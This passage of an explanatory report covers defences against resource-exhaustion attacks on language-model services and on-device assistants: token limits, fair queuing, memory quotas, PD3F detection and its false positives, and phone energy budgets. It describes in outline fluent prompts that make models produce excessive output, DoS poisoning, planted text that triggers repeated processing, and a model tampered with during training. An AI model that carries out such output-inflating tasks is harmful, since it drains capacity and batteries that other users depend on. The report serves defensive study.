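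An output cap applies to each step separately, so an agent also needs a budget for the whole task. An agent that reaches this budget mid-task may leave a customer's files half edited, a risk that doesn't arise with a chatbot's cap. Zhang and colleagues found that defences for agents remain largely unexplored.

### Counting tokens instead of requests

Many services limit each customer's requests per minute. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, explain why this works badly when requests differ in size. If one customer's requests have 2,000 tokens and another's have 200, an equal number of requests gives the first customer ten times as much service. The limit also turns requests away even when the server is idle.

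On the small chatbot from the earlier examples, ten ordinary answers a minute use less than 2% of capacity, while ten inflated ones use a third. A limit of 4,020 tokens a minute would allow 20 ordinary answers or one inflated one. Because an answer's length isn't known in advance, the server must either deduct tokens as it generates them or reserve the maximum at the start. Reserving the maximum penalises customers who allow long answers but usually get short ones. Both methods inconvenience someone who needs only one very long report a day.

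Tokens are still an imperfect measure of work. Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, ran 32 requests together and increased the text held for each from 3,840 to 122,880 tokens. Each decode step then took 2.7 to 3.8 times as long with a Qwen and a Llama model, but only 1.1 times as long with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which compresses what it stores. A token limit therefore undercounts the work of serving customers with long documents, much more on some models than on others.

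A memory quota limits how much of the KV cache one customer can occupy. On the card with room for 180,000 tokens, a quota of one quarter of the cache allows one request of 32,768 tokens at a time, or about 110 ordinary requests of 400. According to Wang and colleagues, a quota below the saturation point prevents one party from filling the cache, if the service applies it to the party as a whole. A firm that wants to analyse five long contracts at once would have to submit them one at a time.

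If the quota applies to each account instead, four accounts can together fill the cache. Using several accounts also weakens request and token limits. A provider can apply its limits to a payment method or an organisation, but then a university with thousands of users may count as one customer. Stricter identity checks also exclude people who want to use the service anonymously.

### Fair queuing by tokens

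Fair queuing divides capacity among the clients who want it, and lets them use whatever others leave over. Network engineers developed it for data packets, whose lengths they know in advance. Sheng and colleagues adapted it to language models in a scheduler called the Virtual Token Counter, which works as follows:

1. The scheduler keeps a counter of the service each client has received. Output tokens can count for more than input tokens, as they do in commercial prices.
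2. When there is room for another request, the scheduler finds the client with the lowest counter among those waiting, and admits that client's oldest request.
3. It adds the prompt's tokens to the counter on admission and each output token as the model generates it, so it never has to predict an answer's length.
4. When a client returns after having nothing in the queue, the scheduler raises the client's counter to at least the lowest one among the clients already waiting. Without this step, a client could save up credit overnight and monopolise the server in the morning.

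Suppose a server can generate 120,000 tokens a minute for four clients. Three light clients each send 100 requests a minute for answers of 200 tokens. A heavy client sends only 50, but each answer has 4,000 tokens. Together they want 260,000 tokens a minute. The last three columns give the tokens each client receives per minute under different rules:

| Client | Requests per minute | Tokens wanted per minute | Order of arrival | One request each in turn | Fair queuing by tokens |
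|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 50 | 200,000 | 92,300 | 104,300 | 60,000 |
| Each light client | 100 | 20,000 | 9,200 | 5,200 | 20,000 |

A limit of 100 requests a minute would not affect the heavy client. Taking turns by request is even worse for the light clients than serving requests in order of arrival, because every turn gives the heavy client 20 times as many tokens. With fair queuing, each client is entitled to 30,000 tokens. The light clients need only 20,000 each, so they get all they need, and the heavy client receives its share plus the 30,000 they leave unused.

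The heavy client loses 70% of what it asked for, whether it is an attacker or a hospital summarising patient records. A provider can give some clients a larger share, usually for a higher price.

The division is only approximate over short periods, because the scheduler doesn't interrupt a running request. Sheng and colleagues proved a limit on the gap in service between any two clients who always have requests waiting. If only output tokens are counted, the limit for a card that holds 180,000 tokens is 360,000 tokens, or three minutes of this server's full output. The gap doesn't grow with the length of the attack, but three minutes is a long time for a chat user to wait.

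Extra accounts undermine this defence too. If the heavy client splits its traffic among three accounts, the six equal shares are 20,000 tokens each, and the light clients still lose nothing. With 12 accounts, each share shrinks to 8,000 tokens, which is less than the light clients would have received if requests were served in order of arrival.

### What serving systems offer now

In November 2026 Lee and colleagues wrote that vLLM and SGLang serve requests in order of arrival. They tested the Virtual Token Counter, which rotates between agents and is available in llm-d, software that distributes requests among several servers. The test used recorded coding-agent sessions on four GPUs. Under heavy load, the rotation made the servers discard cached text and compute it again, which slowed the requests already running.

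Providers may hesitate to give up throughput for fairness. One method that Lee and colleagues tested keeps an agent's cached text in GPU memory while the agent waits for a tool. With this method, the system completed up to 3.5 times as much work as it did when serving in order of arrival. But as more agents shared the GPU, the delay for the worst-off 1% grew from 3.5 to 25.5 times what it would have been with an equal share of the hardware.

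Duru estimates how far each agent has fallen behind an equal share and serves the most delayed agents first. In its developers' test, it reduced the delay of the worst-off 1% by 44% on average, with 92% to 127% of the throughput of the systems they compared it with. The test had no attackers. Duru gives equal shares to agents rather than customers, so someone who starts ten agents gets ten shares. It also adds GPUs when the most delayed agents take more than five times as long as they would alone. During an attack, the extra GPUs would shorten the delay but increase the provider's bill.

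Customers can also buy protection. Lee and colleagues list services that sell dedicated GPUs, reserved capacity or priority over other traffic. Customers on standard and discounted plans then bear more of the delay when the shared hardware is full.

### Letting small requests pass, and keeping capacity spare

When the request at the front of the queue needs more memory than is free, the scheduler can skip it and start smaller requests from further back. Suppose a card has room for 10,000 more tokens and the next request is a 30,000-token document. Skipping the document lets the scheduler start 25 ordinary requests of 400 tokens each, instead of starting none while it waits for room.

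The person with the document may then wait indefinitely, because new small requests keep taking memory as it becomes free. To deal with this, Duru admits an agent that has fallen too far behind even if this exceeds the normal memory budget, which risks pushing other agents' text out of the cache. Wang and colleagues expect skipping and fair queuing to remove most of the queue blocking, but warn that aggressive fairness can starve users with long texts. Neither method frees the memory that hostile requests already hold, so everyone's text may still arrive more slowly.

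Spare capacity lets the provider serve everyone, and eight GPUs neutralised the saturation attack that crippled a single GPU, but it is expensive. If 5% of requests need 20 times as much compute as normal, a service at 70% utilisation needs 37% more hardware to keep up, and 95% more to return to 70%. The reserve must be available at the busiest hour and is partly idle the rest of the time. All customers pay for it through higher prices, including those who would have accepted an occasional delay.

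### Why heavy use and hostile use look alike

A provider could restrict far fewer people if it could recognise hostile requests. Filters that look for garbled or suspicious text miss attacks written in fluent, ordinary language. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *NaturalSloth* that such language is often enough for an attack. They started with human-written instructions that set impractical and pointless tasks, then used several AI agents to produce many more. These instructions consistently caused excessive output across a wide range of open and commercial models, and existing defences had significant limitations against them.

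Plain requests for very long outputs had worked poorly two years earlier. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test of 125 such requests on seven models. The average output stayed below 2,000 tokens because most models refused or stopped early. The two studies used different instructions, so changes in the models may not fully explain the difference. Models that reliably complete long tasks are more useful to customers, but they probably also complete more pointless ones.

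To catch these requests, a provider would have to judge whether a task is worth doing. A software tester may need thousands of lines of meaningless data, and a novelist may want a whole chapter rewritten ten times. Their requests can resemble hostile ones in both wording and the amount of computation they require.

### A dedicated defence and its false positives

*PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies suspicious requests by their resource use instead of their wording. It records each request's running time, peak GPU memory and activity, and input and output lengths, and compares these with past ordinary requests. If a request uses far more than normal and also has an unusual pattern, the sender's reputation score falls, and the server handles that user's later requests after other people's.

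A low score also shortens answers. The score sets a soft limit on output, between twice the average answer length and the system's maximum. If answers average 250 tokens and the maximum is 4,096, a user with half the initial score gets a limit of about 2,300. Past the limit, the software makes the end-of-sequence token more likely, so the model tends to finish soon instead of being cut off mid-sentence.

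The researchers tested PD3F against three kinds of attack on six Llama, Qwen and Mistral models from 2023 and 2024. It detected 90% to 100% of the hostile requests. Total throughput was 1.2 to 2.6 times as high as when the server handled requests in order of arrival, and the improvement for ordinary users was larger. However, the server processed only one request at a time. With continuous batching, there would be less delay for PD3F to remove.

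The PD3F paper says in its conclusion that the defence has no false positives for ordinary requests, but its appendix lists some. On Mistral-7B, 5% to 7% of the flagged requests were ordinary, compared with less than 1% on the other five models. These percentages depend on the proportion of attacks in the test, because they are shares of flagged requests. The main experiment appears to have had ten hostile requests for every 50 ordinary ones. If the detection test had the same mix, the 7% figure means that PD3F flagged about 1.4% of ordinary requests. At that rate, on a service where one request in a thousand is hostile, it would flag about 14 ordinary requests for every hostile one.

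Users who need long answers might fare worse, but the experiments did not test this. The ordinary requests were school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and short programming tasks, and Zhang and colleagues state that neither of their two categories for legitimate requests with longer outputs appeared. The effect on accuracy is also unclear. With 100 questions per test, one Qwen model's score on everyday reasoning fell from 68% to 59%, while a Llama model's mathematics score rose from 72% to 90%. It is not obvious how delaying requests and shortening answers could improve mathematics, so something else probably affected the scores.

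PD3F may slow a service even when nobody attacks. The paper describes its normal performance as comparable to that of simpler schedulers, but on Llama-70B, 50 ordinary requests took 132 minutes with PD3F and 79 minutes in order of arrival. Some other models were faster with PD3F. On a server that handles one request at a time, changing the order can't change the total time, so the answers must have differed in length or the server in speed. Two simple schedulers also differed by about a third on Llama-8B, which suggests that small differences mean little. The slowdown on Llama-70B is twice as large and is worth testing again.

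### Limits on phones and other devices

A phone can limit the energy spent on each task, which protects against both long inputs and long outputs. On the phone with a 15.4 Wh battery that uses 0.3 joules per token, a limit of 0.1% of a full charge is about 55 joules. This allows 185 tokens, more than three times the length of a normal 50-token summary. On the Pixel 8 Pro, however, the Qwen model used 154 joules just to read a short question, so the same limit would stop it before it wrote anything. Manufacturers would have to set the limit separately for each phone and model.

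Ehsani and colleagues showed that software can estimate a task's energy use on an ordinary Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra through the phone's system interfaces, without special access. They kept other programs from interfering, let the phone cool between runs and repeated their measurements. An energy budget enforced in daily use would lack these controls, so it would need a generous margin for error.

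A budget per task doesn't limit the number of tasks, so the phone also needs a daily limit on the battery charge it uses to process text from strangers. A limit of 2% of the charge covers about 74 normal summaries. Once hostile messages have used it up, the owner gets no more of these summaries that day, but the attack can't use any more of the battery this way. Someone in several busy group chats could reach the same limit without any attack.

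Heat-aware limits slow or stop the model before the phone becomes uncomfortable to hold. If the phone pauses and finishes the answer later, the attack still drains the battery. If the phone cancels the answer, people in hot weather lose long answers they would have received on a cool day.

A robot needs a token limit based on how fast its processor runs when hot. For the delivery robot, a fixed cap of about 53 tokens is safe whether the processor is hot or cool, but it cuts off some careful decisions that the robot could have finished in time when cool.

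Limits on background work reduce the harm when an assistant processes the same planted text repeatedly. The assistant can wait until the owner opens a message before summarising it, keep that summary instead of making a new one after every reply, and refuse to retry a task that has reached its cap. It can also leave long documents until the phone is charging. The owner then has to wait for summaries that would otherwise have been ready, and the delay is worse for people who rely on an assistant to read their messages aloud.

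None of these limits repairs a model that somebody tampered with during training. For their activity-recognition networks, Hasan and colleagues tried pruning, which removes the less important parts of a network. Removing 10% of the neurons reduced energy use and delay with little change in accuracy, but heavier pruning made the network less accurate, so a watch running it would misidentify more of its owner's activities. Pruning also reduced the energy use of untampered networks, so the saving doesn't show that it removed the tampering. The researchers measured both the attack and the pruning only on a desktop computer, and the savings on a watch might be much smaller.
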